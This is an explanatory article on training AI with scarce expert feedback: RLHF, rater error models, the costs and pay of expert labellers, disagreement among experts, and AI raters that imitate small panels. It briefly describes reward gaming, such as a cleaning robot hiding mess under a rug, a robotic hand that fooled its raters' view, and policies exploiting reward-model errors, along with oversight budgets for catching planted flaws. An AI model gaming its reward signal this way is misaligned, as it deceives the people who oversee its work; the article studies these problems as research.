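# Training AI with scarce expert feedback, and AI raters that imitate the experts

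## What is the problem, and what solutions have been proposed?

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents partly on human judgements of the systems' outputs. A person picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training shifts the model towards answers of that kind. Almost anyone can do this for a casual question, but few people can reliably judge a diagnosis, a legal brief or a change to a large program. Those experts are slow and expensive, and training needs thousands of judgements. One proposed solution is to train an AI to judge as a small group of trusted experts would, and to let it do most of the judging.

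### Training on human feedback

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned high rewards. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Most tasks have no score, and nobody knows how to write a formula over a robot's sensor readings that is high exactly when the robot has scrambled an egg well. A person could watch and score each attempt, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and having people score all of it would be far too expensive. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge a small sample of the attempts and trained a second model to predict their judgements on the rest.

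First, the policy (the model being trained) produces a batch of outputs. In the 2017 experiments, these were clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each one or two seconds long. Raters then compare the outputs in pairs and say which they prefer, and each judgement is called a label. In the experiments, raters could also call a tie or decline to compare a pair, and the developers discarded the pairs that raters declined. Next, the developers fit a reward model to the labels so that it tends to give a higher score to the output the raters preferred. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model, a step that needs no human raters. The updated policy produces new outputs, raters compare some of them, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues found that this fresh feedback kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

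Raters saw less than 1 per cent of the policy's interactions with its environment and took three to five seconds for each comparison. Only about an hour of human time was needed to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The raters were not experts and did not need to be, because anyone can see whether a figure has landed on its feet.

Language models' answers are harder to rate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public set of ratings. Someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The person correctly preferred the second answer, but a rater who did not follow South African politics might have preferred the shorter one.

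*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version of the pipeline that later language models adopted. OpenAI hired 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They first wrote good answers for the model to copy, which gave training a decent starting point, and then ranked the model's own outputs. The company fitted a reward model to the rankings and used it to train the language model on prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 without this training, which had 175 billion. A modest amount of feedback can therefore change a model's behavior substantially, and it matters who provides it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their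 contractors and researchers.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Without one, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift towards outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. The reward model's score is only a proxy reward, a stand-in for the score the raters would give.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it alongside training on example answers and training on "verifiable" rewards, where a program checks the result. For example, a program can check a maths problem with a known answer without a rater. Raters still matter for work that a program cannot check, which includes much specialist work.

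### How raters go wrong

To learn from comparisons, a developer has to assume something about the mistakes in them. The usual assumption gives every output a quality U, which the learner cannot see, and takes the rater to choose output i over output j with probability

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(U_i − U_j)))

where b is the rater's reliability. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, use this form and call b the rater's "rationality". At b = 0 the rater is flipping a coin, and as b grows the rater picks the better output almost every time.

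If two answers differ in quality by 2, a rater with reliability b = 1 picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88 per cent. A rater with b = 0.25 picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62 per cent. The first rater would also drop to 62 per cent if the gap in quality shrank to 0.5, because the probability depends only on the product of reliability and gap.

The formula implies that people almost never make mistakes when one output is far better than the other. In practice, people misclick and lose concentration at some constant rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that an answer was random. The formula also depends only on the difference in quality between two outputs, so a reward model fitted to comparisons can learn how much better one answer is than another, but not whether either is good.

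Random errors that cancel out over many labels are called noise, and under this model they do little lasting harm. A single label from the rater with b = 0.25 provides almost no information, but over thousands of labels on the same pair from such raters, the share favouring the better answer settles near 62 per cent. If b is known, the learner can recover the true gap of 2 by taking the natural logarithm of the odds (0.62 to 0.38), which is about 0.5, and dividing it by 0.25.

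Collecting more labels does not cancel out bias. Suppose that raters unknowingly give three extra points to any answer that sounds confident, and that the worse answer of a pair is the confident one. They see the worse answer as better by 1 point. A rater with b = 1 then picks it 73 per cent of the time, and a thousand more labels only reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model.

### An exchange in 2022

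In 2022 a reader of LessWrong, a web forum whose members have long discussed AI risk, responded to a warning that the errors in human feedback are not random, so an AI that learned the feedback perfectly would learn a false picture of what people want. The reader thought the obvious remedies were to have the AI expect more random errors, give more weight to raters who had shown better judgement, and let fewer people do the rating. What was wrong with these ideas?

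Rachel Freedman, a safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, answered each of them. Allowing for random errors solves the easy part, since uniformly random noise "isn't much of a problem". Errors are harder to handle when they are biased in a direction the AI doesn't know. To infer people's values from their ratings, the AI must also assume a model of how people decide, and even a slightly wrong model can lead it to the wrong values.

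Later in 2022, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* gave some support to tuning the rater model. Fitting the rationality parameter b to the person, instead of using a default value, improved what the system learned, even when the person was systematically biased. Lowering b makes the learner discount a biased rater, but b cannot fall below zero, so no setting can reverse a wrong preference.

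When someone suggested giving better raters more weight, Freedman replied "I'm working on it, stay tuned", and two papers followed in 2023. Barnett and colleagues built a learner that uses each rater's reliability to choose which one to ask, and found that the less reliable rater is often more informative. If a rater usually prefers A to B but sometimes picks B by mistake, those mistakes show that the two are close, whereas a perfect rater's choices show only that A is better.

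*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) added the cost of feedback to the problem. At each step, its learner decides whether to act on what it knows or pay for another comparison, and which rater to ask, so it can weigh an expensive expert against a cheap but erratic rater. In a simulated task of recommending research conferences, it beat methods that gathered feedback on a fixed schedule and methods that did not choose between raters. Most deployed systems treat all their labels as coming from one person, although the annotators and researchers behind three well-known RLHF projects disagreed on 23 to 37 per cent of comparisons.

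Both papers deal with noise. Freedman and colleagues assume that all raters share one standard of quality and differ only in their random errors and their fees. If every cheap rater overrates confident answers, choosing carefully among them will not correct that bias.

That leaves the third suggestion, using fewer and better raters, which addresses bias directly, at least where the trusted people do not share the crowd's bias. Freedman objected that capable systems need a great deal of feedback, which is already expensive, and that using only trusted experts, or training every rater beforehand, would make it more so. The reply went on to suggest that one way around this is to "train AI systems themselves to give feedback, in imitation of a small ..." of people.

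The suggestion was one sentence long and came with no design or data, though Paul Christiano had written about related schemes years before. In a sense RLHF already does this, because a reward model is an AI that imitates raters. The suggestion differs in whose judgement the AI copies and in how few examples of that judgement it gets. Freedman's own first point also applies to it. A crowd's random errors cancel when a developer averages the ratings, but a single AI rater scores every output. If it has misread the experts on some kind of case, it will tend to repeat the error each time that case comes up, so replacing a crowd with an AI rater can replace noise with bias.

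### Too expensive to judge, or impossible to judge

Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. They use the term both when experts can judge the outputs but don't have time to judge them all, and when the outputs are beyond any human judge. Imitating experts belongs to the first situation, since it requires expert judgements to imitate. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both situations under one heading. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. According to the same paper, there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using the protocols from this research in production.

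The 2016 definition comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues), which explains it with an office-cleaning robot. The developer wants the robot to do work that the user would be happy with after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training run, so training relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot can do well on both signals by sweeping the mess under the rug.

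Amodei and colleagues suggested combining occasional use of the hard-to-obtain judgement with constant use of an easier one. They called one version semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts, but its performance on all of them counts. Learning from that fraction alone would be very slow, so the system does better to work out which easily obtained signals predict the detailed inspection, and under what conditions. The robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good guide, and later that checking for dirt is easier and still useful. Hiding the mess would make the easier signal a worse predictor of the true reward, so Amodei and colleagues expected such a system to avoid it. In a more active version, the system chooses which attempts receive the true reward.

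People could also supply rough rules or overall statistics in place of individual judgements, or a top-level system that receives rare rewards could set frequent ones for the systems below it. All of these were research proposals, and the first recommended experiment was a small one, balancing a pole on a cart with the reward visible in a random 10 per cent of episodes.

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argued that discussions of the subject focus too much on outputs that no human could understand, and that the more central case is an AI that takes many actions, any one of which a person could assess given enough time. In an example from the discussion under the post, an AI agent fixes a bug by writing code, running tests and submitting the change. To judge how good the change is and whether it introduces a vulnerability, a reviewer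 must understand the relevant parts of the program, the new tests and the purpose of the fix, but does not have to know the best possible fix.

Shlegeris calls the human labour available to check each action the per-action oversight budget. Suppose a company can buy 1,000 hours of expert review. Spread over 500 code changes, that is two hours each, and a good engineer may well find a planted flaw. Spread over 100,000 changes, it is 36 seconds each, and the same engineer will miss it. On this view, better oversight means getting more accuracy out of the same human time. In the extreme case, checking a single action would cost more than the whole project, so no realistic budget would be enough. Shlegeris expects the first really dangerous systems to be not much smarter than people, so their actions would seldom be that subtle but would often be too subtle for the per-action budget. The post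 gives reasoning for this forecast but no measurements.

The same framing suggests an alternative to AI raters. If larger models learn more from each label, the best plan may be to buy far fewer labels and spend far more on each. A developer could then get all its labels from experts, without crowd workers or an AI that imitates the experts. Shlegeris treated this as an open question and asked for research on how the trade-off between the number and quality of labels changes with model size.

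Experts can also be too slow, and more money does not easily fix this. Shlegeris distinguishes throughput, how many labels a budget buys, from latency, how long each label takes to arrive. Hiring a second panel of experts doubles the number of labels but does not shorten a two-hour code review. Late labels are a problem when an agent must wait for approval before a risky step. They also hurt training, because the policy has changed by the time its old outputs are labeled. Amodei and colleagues raised both problems in 2016 when they considered having a human approve a robot's risky experiments. The robot might need to try too many things, or to act too fast for anyone to judge.

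## What does expert feedback cost, and how much does training use?

A small trusted group can do all the rating itself only if training needs few labels. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used only about 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took their contractors between half an hour and five hours. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36, or 0.7 cents each, based on five hours of work at the US minimum wage. Renting the computer for an Atari training run cost about $25. Because labour and computing cost similar amounts, they saw little to gain from methods that needed even fewer labels.

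### From thousands of labels to more than a million

Language models need far more feedback, though the counts are hard to compare. For OpenAI's 2022 model, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the dataset contains roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. These carry less information than the same number of independent judgements, because comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones.

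A year later, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for its chat model in 14 weekly batches, an average of about 100,000 a week (*Llama 2*, 2023). OpenAI's earlier summarisation dataset had 176,625, and Anthropic's two datasets for a helpful and harmless assistant had about 166,000 in total. A typical Meta example had nearly four turns of conversation and about 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), roughly twice the length of a summarisation example. The reward model's accuracy was still rising with more data when it had been trained on all 1.4 million comparisons.

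Meta could not have bought all of these at the start, because the reward model needs fresh labels as the policy changes. Before each round of training, the company gathered new comparisons on the latest version of the policy. When Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the beginning, the policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys.

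Developers reveal less about their current data. Lambert reports that the industry regards human preference data as a major technical advantage, and that a typical contract for it runs for about six weeks, with a smaller one costing around $500,000. AI-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones as examples for a model to copy, but people still supply preferences, prompts and tasks at the edge of what models can do.

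Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts for AI developers, pays those experts more than $4 million a day, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report that draws on Fast Company and Mercor's own pages. At an average of about $110 an hour, that pays for roughly 36,000 hours of work a day from one supplier.

Much of that work is no longer picking the better of two answers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") describes a project in which several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, each with an ideal answer and a detailed rubric for judging other answers. Each task took hours. Some workers grade other people's rubrics, and some write requests that current models fail. In one kind of project, teams of lawyers or bankers act out a fictional company's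 business and produce a hundred or more documents, which another team uses to test a model. A developer can use one rubric to score any number of answers, so counting labels understates how much judgement it has bought.

### What an hour of judgement costs

Reports of Mercor's average pay range from $105 to around $125 an hour. The lowest figure is from CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, and the highest is from Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, who spoke to Fast Company. Mercor's own page gives $111, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives $110 for October 2026. According to figures Mercor compiled from job sites, the average AI trainer earns $31 an hour.

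The highest rates come from individual job listings. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats several rates reported by Bloomberg, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan lists rates at Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor.

| Work | Pay per hour | Kind of figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rating tasks | $12–25 | typical range | Dagens PS |
| AI trainers in general | $31 | average | Dagens PS |
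| Generalists at Mercor | $50 | listing | CBS News |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | advertised range | Dagens PS |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | advertised range | Dagens PS |
| Psychiatry specialists at Mercor | up to $350 | listing | CBS News |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | listing | PYMNTS |
| Consultants and investment bankers at Surge AI | $300–500 | listings | Al Bayan |
| Venture capital partners at Surge AI | up to $1,000 | listing | Al Bayan |

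Few people earn the rates at the bottom of the table. Deel, an international hiring and payroll company, found that 6 per cent of AI trainers earned more than $100 an hour for their expertise in 2025, while 30 per cent earned between $15 and $20, according to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*.

Pay within the same field can also vary widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public listings, compared jobs in law, medicine and finance that were open to US residents on 4 December 2026. The median offer was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The category is broad, and the two companies may well be looking for different people, so a developer who orders "expert labels" without specifying the experts could get people hired at either rate.

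Pay also varies by location. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and the price of a label from a capable AI model at less than one cent. By these figures, a human label costs at least 100 times as much as an AI label, and often 1,000 times as much. The AI price assumes a fairly quick judgement. A model that read a whole program and reasoned about it at length would cost more, but the cost would have to rise a hundredfold to match the cheapest human label.

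### Why developers went looking for specialists

As models improved, ordinary raters found less to correct. Meta saw an early sign of this with Llama 2, when it checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as those its annotators had written. The company moved more of its annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. Lambert writes that synthetic data has since generally taken over wherever models have become more reliable than people, while people remain necessary at the frontier of what models can do.

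According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on general ratings became good at sounding clever but were often too unreliable for real work. Programming, where a program can check the work, was an exception. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write down what a good one looks like. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN that a PitchBook analyst valued the resulting market at $17 billion or more.

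The standard for a useful expert keeps rising. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, told Fast Company that he devised problems he expected no model to solve for two years, and the latest ChatGPT answered them in half an hour.

Foody says that AI labs want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply, but he has a commercial interest in saying so because Mercor sells experts' work. In Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), he also said that Mercor would grow its 30,000 contractors "by many orders of magnitude", though three orders of magnitude would be 30 million people. Many workers instead describe a surplus of labor. On one project in Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, the client cut the time allowed for each task while the workforce tripled, and people had to compete for assignments.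 But Lambert, who writes from the buyer's side, also describes suppliers as short of capacity, and says that developers must book work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead. There is probably a shortage of certain specialists at any given time, but a surplus of people who can write and reason well.

### A million comparisons

Suppose a developer wants one million comparisons and each takes a rater five minutes. That is about 83,000 hours of work, which would cost about $9.2 million at $110 an hour, or about $2.6 million at the general rate of $31. The cost per comparison would be $9.17 or $2.58, both within Lambert's range for human labels. At under a cent a label, an AI rater would label all one million comparisons for less than $10,000.

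Experts therefore cost about three and a half times as much as general raters, which a large developer can afford. Lambert thinks companies probably already spend millions of dollars on preference data that they never use for a final model.

Expert time is harder to get than the money to pay for it. A panel of 20 trusted experts who each work 30 hours a week would provide 600 hours, or 7,200 comparisons, a week. They would need about 139 weeks to finish, more than two and a half years. Doubling their pay would double the bill without adding any hours. To finish in 14 weeks, the time Meta's collection took, the developer would need about 200 trusted experts. Mercor's entire workforce could supply the hours in less than three days, but most of those people would have the wrong expertise, and the developer would know almost none of them.

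Thirty hours a week is also a high estimate. Scale AI's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) reported that 94 per cent of annotators had other work, studies or caring duties, based on a survey Oxford Economics carried out for the company. Mercor's figures also suggest shorter hours. Mercor says 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If it pays them $4 million a day in total, the average one earns about $930 a week, which is eight or nine hours' work at $110 an hour. A panel of 20 working those hours would need more than nine years.

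Five minutes may also be too short. It is enough time to compare two moderately long answers, but a careful review of a code change can take two hours. At that rate, the full-time panel would deliver 300 judgements a week. In 2017, when a comparison took about four seconds, the same panel could have made one million comparisons in about 1,100 hours of work, or two weeks.

### What the hourly rate leaves out

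Finding the experts adds to the cost. Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that the company uses an AI to interview them by video and pays $250 for a successful referral. Clients cover such costs through Mercor's margin. In June 2026 its gross revenue reached a rate of $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day, while it pays experts about $4 million a day. The two figures may come from different months, but they suggest that clients pay perhaps a third more than the experts receive. At that markup, the $9.2 million bill becomes about $12 million.

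New raters need training even when they know their field. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each task, ran an onboarding process and answered questions in a shared chat room. Gold reported that doctors who work through Mercor first agree on a rubric with other experts in their field, then grade answers against it. Each rubric therefore takes several people's time. Lambert describes the first weeks of a contract as calibration, and expects developers to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. If they discard a fifth of all labels, each label they keep costs a quarter more.

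Checking the labels adds further cost. Even screened and trained raters often disagree, so a single label is uncertain. Having a second expert judge every item would double the hours in the example to 167,000. Meta found that labels from different vendors could lead to markedly different model performance, and recommended checking even vendor-supplied data.

Developers must also make sure that the judgement is human, or they will pay an expert's rate for a chatbot's opinion. A retail specialist in 凤凰网's report switched off the time-tracking software and asked two chatbots for help after the time limit for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Mercor forbids this, and a spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI.

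Lambert reports that some suppliers delivered the agreed data only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Scale AI and several other defendants denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims by workers in California over unpaid wages and expenses. As of 17 November 2026, the judge had not ruled on final approval of the settlement.

With a small panel, delay may be harder to avoid than any of the expenses. Suppliers schedule their experts weeks or months ahead, so a developer who realises that the model isn't ready for rating cannot always postpone the work. Data that cannot go straight into training goes stale. If Meta had relied on the panel of 20, at five minutes a comparison, each weekly batch of 100,000 comparisons would have taken 14 weeks to label.

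## Who counts as a trusted rater, and who decides?

An AI rater learns its panel's standard and applies it to every output, so a poor choice of panel affects everything the policy learns. People may trust a rater because the rater knows the subject, works carefully, is honest, agrees with what the developer wants, or has a legitimate claim to judge on other people's behalf. Many raters have only some of these qualities.

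### What trust can rest on

Even careful people may not know enough, or see enough, to judge well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study in which people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors. In another experiment, people trained a robotic hand to reach for an object while watching it on a flat screen. The hand instead learned to move between the object and their viewpoint, and they could not tell the difference.

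Other raters could find an error but don't look. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred answers with links that did not work. Clicking the links would have exposed the problem, though Anthropic had not expected the workers to do much fact-checking.

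Dishonesty is rarer, or at least people admit to it less often. One contractor who had trained models for several firms said they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes chose the worst one on purpose, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Random choices only add noise, but deliberately choosing the worst answer pushes the reward model towards worse answers.

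A knowledgeable, careful and honest rater can still want something different from what the developer wants. In an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters liked summaries that copied sentences straight from the article, and the model learned to copy. The raters thought the results were good, though the researchers found them fairly poor.

Legitimacy is a separate matter from expertise. A cardiologist may know better than anyone what a drug does, but has no special authority over how much risk a patient should accept for a longer life.

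### How developers choose raters

After the copied summaries, OpenAI selected and trained its raters to agree with its researchers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments". The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few raters, then wrote instructions for a larger group. New raters did a paid trial on a shared set of examples, where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters stayed on if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, so in effect they were already imitating a small trusted group.

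Ouyang and colleagues screened candidate raters for their 2022 chatbot in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement with their own labels on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, and the scores for these had to average about 6 out of 7. Finally, they said for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise offensive speech. OpenAI relied on these self-reports because it wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

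Anthropic found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80 per cent of its data. It decided whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and did not screen for agreement. It guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. When it later checked, its researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63 per cent of the time.

Some screening tests mainly check that raters are careful. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, required candidates to judge at least nine of ten easy pairs of responses correctly, and recruited 16 of the 50 who tried. Other developers rely on credentials. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, required at least four years in the occupation, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and its experts averaged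 14 years of experience. Commercial suppliers screen far more people. According to Bianet, the AI avatars that interview applicants also treat pacing and enunciation as signs of logical thinking, which seems a weak guide to whether someone can judge a legal brief.

Raters are still checked after they are hired. Stiennon's team drew 10 to 20 per cent of each rater's questions from a shared pool so that it could compare raters, and it fired the worst performers. It also repeated one kind of comparison in most batches to see whether raters' standards were drifting. In the 2019 project, the supplier hid questions with known answers among the real ones.

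Little evidence shows that screening raters for agreement improves the data. Ouyang's team also hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test, and its members agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the screened group. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters who agreed with them least did not make the reward model more accurate. Neither result comes from a controlled test of screening, and both concern work that needs no specialist knowledge. But a developer who hires raters for agreement will measure high agreement whether or not the raters are right.

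### How far experts agree

The often-quoted range of 23 to 37 per cent disagreement comes from three papers published from 2020 to 2022, and it mixes disagreement between raters and researchers with disagreement among raters. More recent figures for experts are not much better, except on narrow tasks such as the one in *Asking the Right Questions* (2025), where reviewers only had to say whether items in two clinical templates matched.

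| Judgement | Who agreed | Agreement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Better of two summaries | Paid raters with researchers | 77% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Better chatbot answer | Screened contractors with each other | 73% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Better chatbot answer | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
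| Better piece of professional work | Experts in the occupation | 71% | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Matching items in clinical templates | Reviewers with each other | 87% | *Asking the Right Questions* |

The professionals in GDPval spent more than an hour on the average comparison, yet they agreed with each other no more often than OpenAI's contractors had in 2022. A developer therefore cannot assume that experts will agree, though this doesn't show that expertise is useless, because the GDPval tasks were much harder.

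The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models' answers to health questions. It involved 262 physicians, 186 of whom judged whether particular answers met written criteria. OpenAI reported agreement of 55 to 75 per cent between physicians, and the same range between physicians and an AI grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians split on 22.5 per cent of all 29,511 cases. Much of their agreement on the rest could be due to chance, because they said that the criterion was met 77 per cent of the time. Two people who gave that verdict at random, at the same rate, would agree on about 65 per cent of cases.

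Replacing a few physicians would do little to reduce the disagreement, because differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their verdicts. Another 82 per cent depended on the case and could not be traced to the physician or the criterion. Some of that may be due to physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsies twice agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

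Disagreement among experts also limits how well any imitation of them can score. OpenAI trained an AI grader for GDPval that agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, five percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other. To estimate the best possible score, we can treat each judgement as a choice between two pieces of work and assume that a perfect imitation always picks the one most experts would prefer.

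- If every pair divided the experts about 82 to 18, two of them would agree 71 per cent of the time (0.82² + 0.18², allowing for rounding). The imitation would match a randomly chosen expert 82 per cent of the time.
- If the experts were unanimous on 42 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would again agree 71 per cent of the time (42 plus half of 58). The imitation could then score no more than 71 per cent.

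The grader is therefore between 5 and 16 points short of the best possible score, and the developer cannot tell where in that range from the agreement rate alone. To find out, the developer would need several experts to rate the same pairs, but 94 per cent of HealthBench cases had only two graders.

Small samples make such comparisons even harder. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), 14 of 30 pairs of human scores (46.7 per cent) fell within ten points of each other, as did 40 per cent of pairs of one human and one automated score. The analysis covered ten assignments with three annotators each.

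Low agreement between an AI rater and humans can also be the humans' fault. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated AI assistants' responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, a typical worker scored 0.32 against the average of the others, and an AI judge scored 0.58 against the workers' average. The researchers looked at cases where the AI and the workers disagreed, and tended to side with the AI. They suspected that the workers knew too little or had spent too little time.

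### When the human rater uses a chatbot

Some labels that developers buy as human judgement come from AI. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several contractors had lost their work on OpenAI projects for using AI to do it. According to IBTimes Australia, one worker said that people were let go for this "all the time" on projects that can have more than 10,000 contractors. Nobody has published a count, so the share of affected labels is unknown.

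Surveys suggest that online workers in academic studies often use chatbots to write their answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues questioned 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 had noticed some written by chatbots. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60 per cent had. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers used chatbots to produce text, and 34 per cent of participants on one platform admitted to using them for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 respondents included in the paper's analysis said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

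These figures concern written answers. People may be less tempted to cheat when rating because it takes less effort, but cheating is also harder to spot, since a click on the better of two answers has no writing style. Even with text, reviewers are told in the guidelines for OpenAI's projects not to trust AI detectors and to look for an overall pattern, such as repetitive phrasing or very fast work. An honest expert who works quickly could therefore be suspected of cheating.

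An AI rater can look better than it is if some of the labels credited to experts secretly come from a chatbot. Suppose the rater agrees with experts' own judgements 66 per cent of the time, but a fifth of the labels come from a chatbot it always agrees with. Its measured agreement would then be 73 per cent, higher than the 71 per cent agreement among GDPval's experts.

### Mistakes and differences of principle

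Two doctors rate an answer that recommends a painkiller. One rejects it, and the other accepts it after overlooking a dangerous interaction with another drug. They share a standard, but one has made a mistake in applying it, so pointing out the interaction should end the disagreement. If both know about the interaction but one thinks a chatbot should always refer such patients to a doctor, they disagree about the standard itself. More labels will show how many doctors hold each view, but somebody still has to decide which view the AI rater should learn.

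A developer can get some idea of which kind of disagreement it is facing. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 73 per cent of the summaries they judged alone and about 95 per cent of those they had discussed. Most of their disagreements were therefore probably errors or misunderstandings, though the researchers were colleagues with a common goal, and people sometimes give way in discussion. In HealthBench, physicians split on 28 per cent of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, and on 13 per cent where it had neither problem. They also split on only 13 per cent of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. Better-written questions would therefore remove some disagreement, but the type of uncertainty explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

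A single overall verdict can hide a disagreement about principle. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 62 per cent of the time when they gave one preference that combined helpfulness and safety. When they judged the two separately, they agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety. Some of the disagreement over the combined preference was apparently about how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

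Developers often decide in the instructions which qualities raters should put first. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same honest rater could therefore prefer one answer during training and the other during evaluation, and follow the instructions both times.

### Whose values does the panel represent?

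If a developer trains an AI rater on ratings from a panel of 20 people and uses it to train a chatbot for millions, the panel's views on contested questions can shape the answers all those users get. This matters a great deal when the panel decides how a chatbot should discuss abortion or when it should refuse a request, but little when the panel is checking code for security flaws.

The people whose preferences shaped existing systems were not a cross-section of the public. Only 19 of OpenAI's contractors answered a voluntary survey for the 2022 model. About half of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34. The researchers also shaped the model by writing the contractors' instructions, and customers shaped it by supplying the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI selected those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues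 did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

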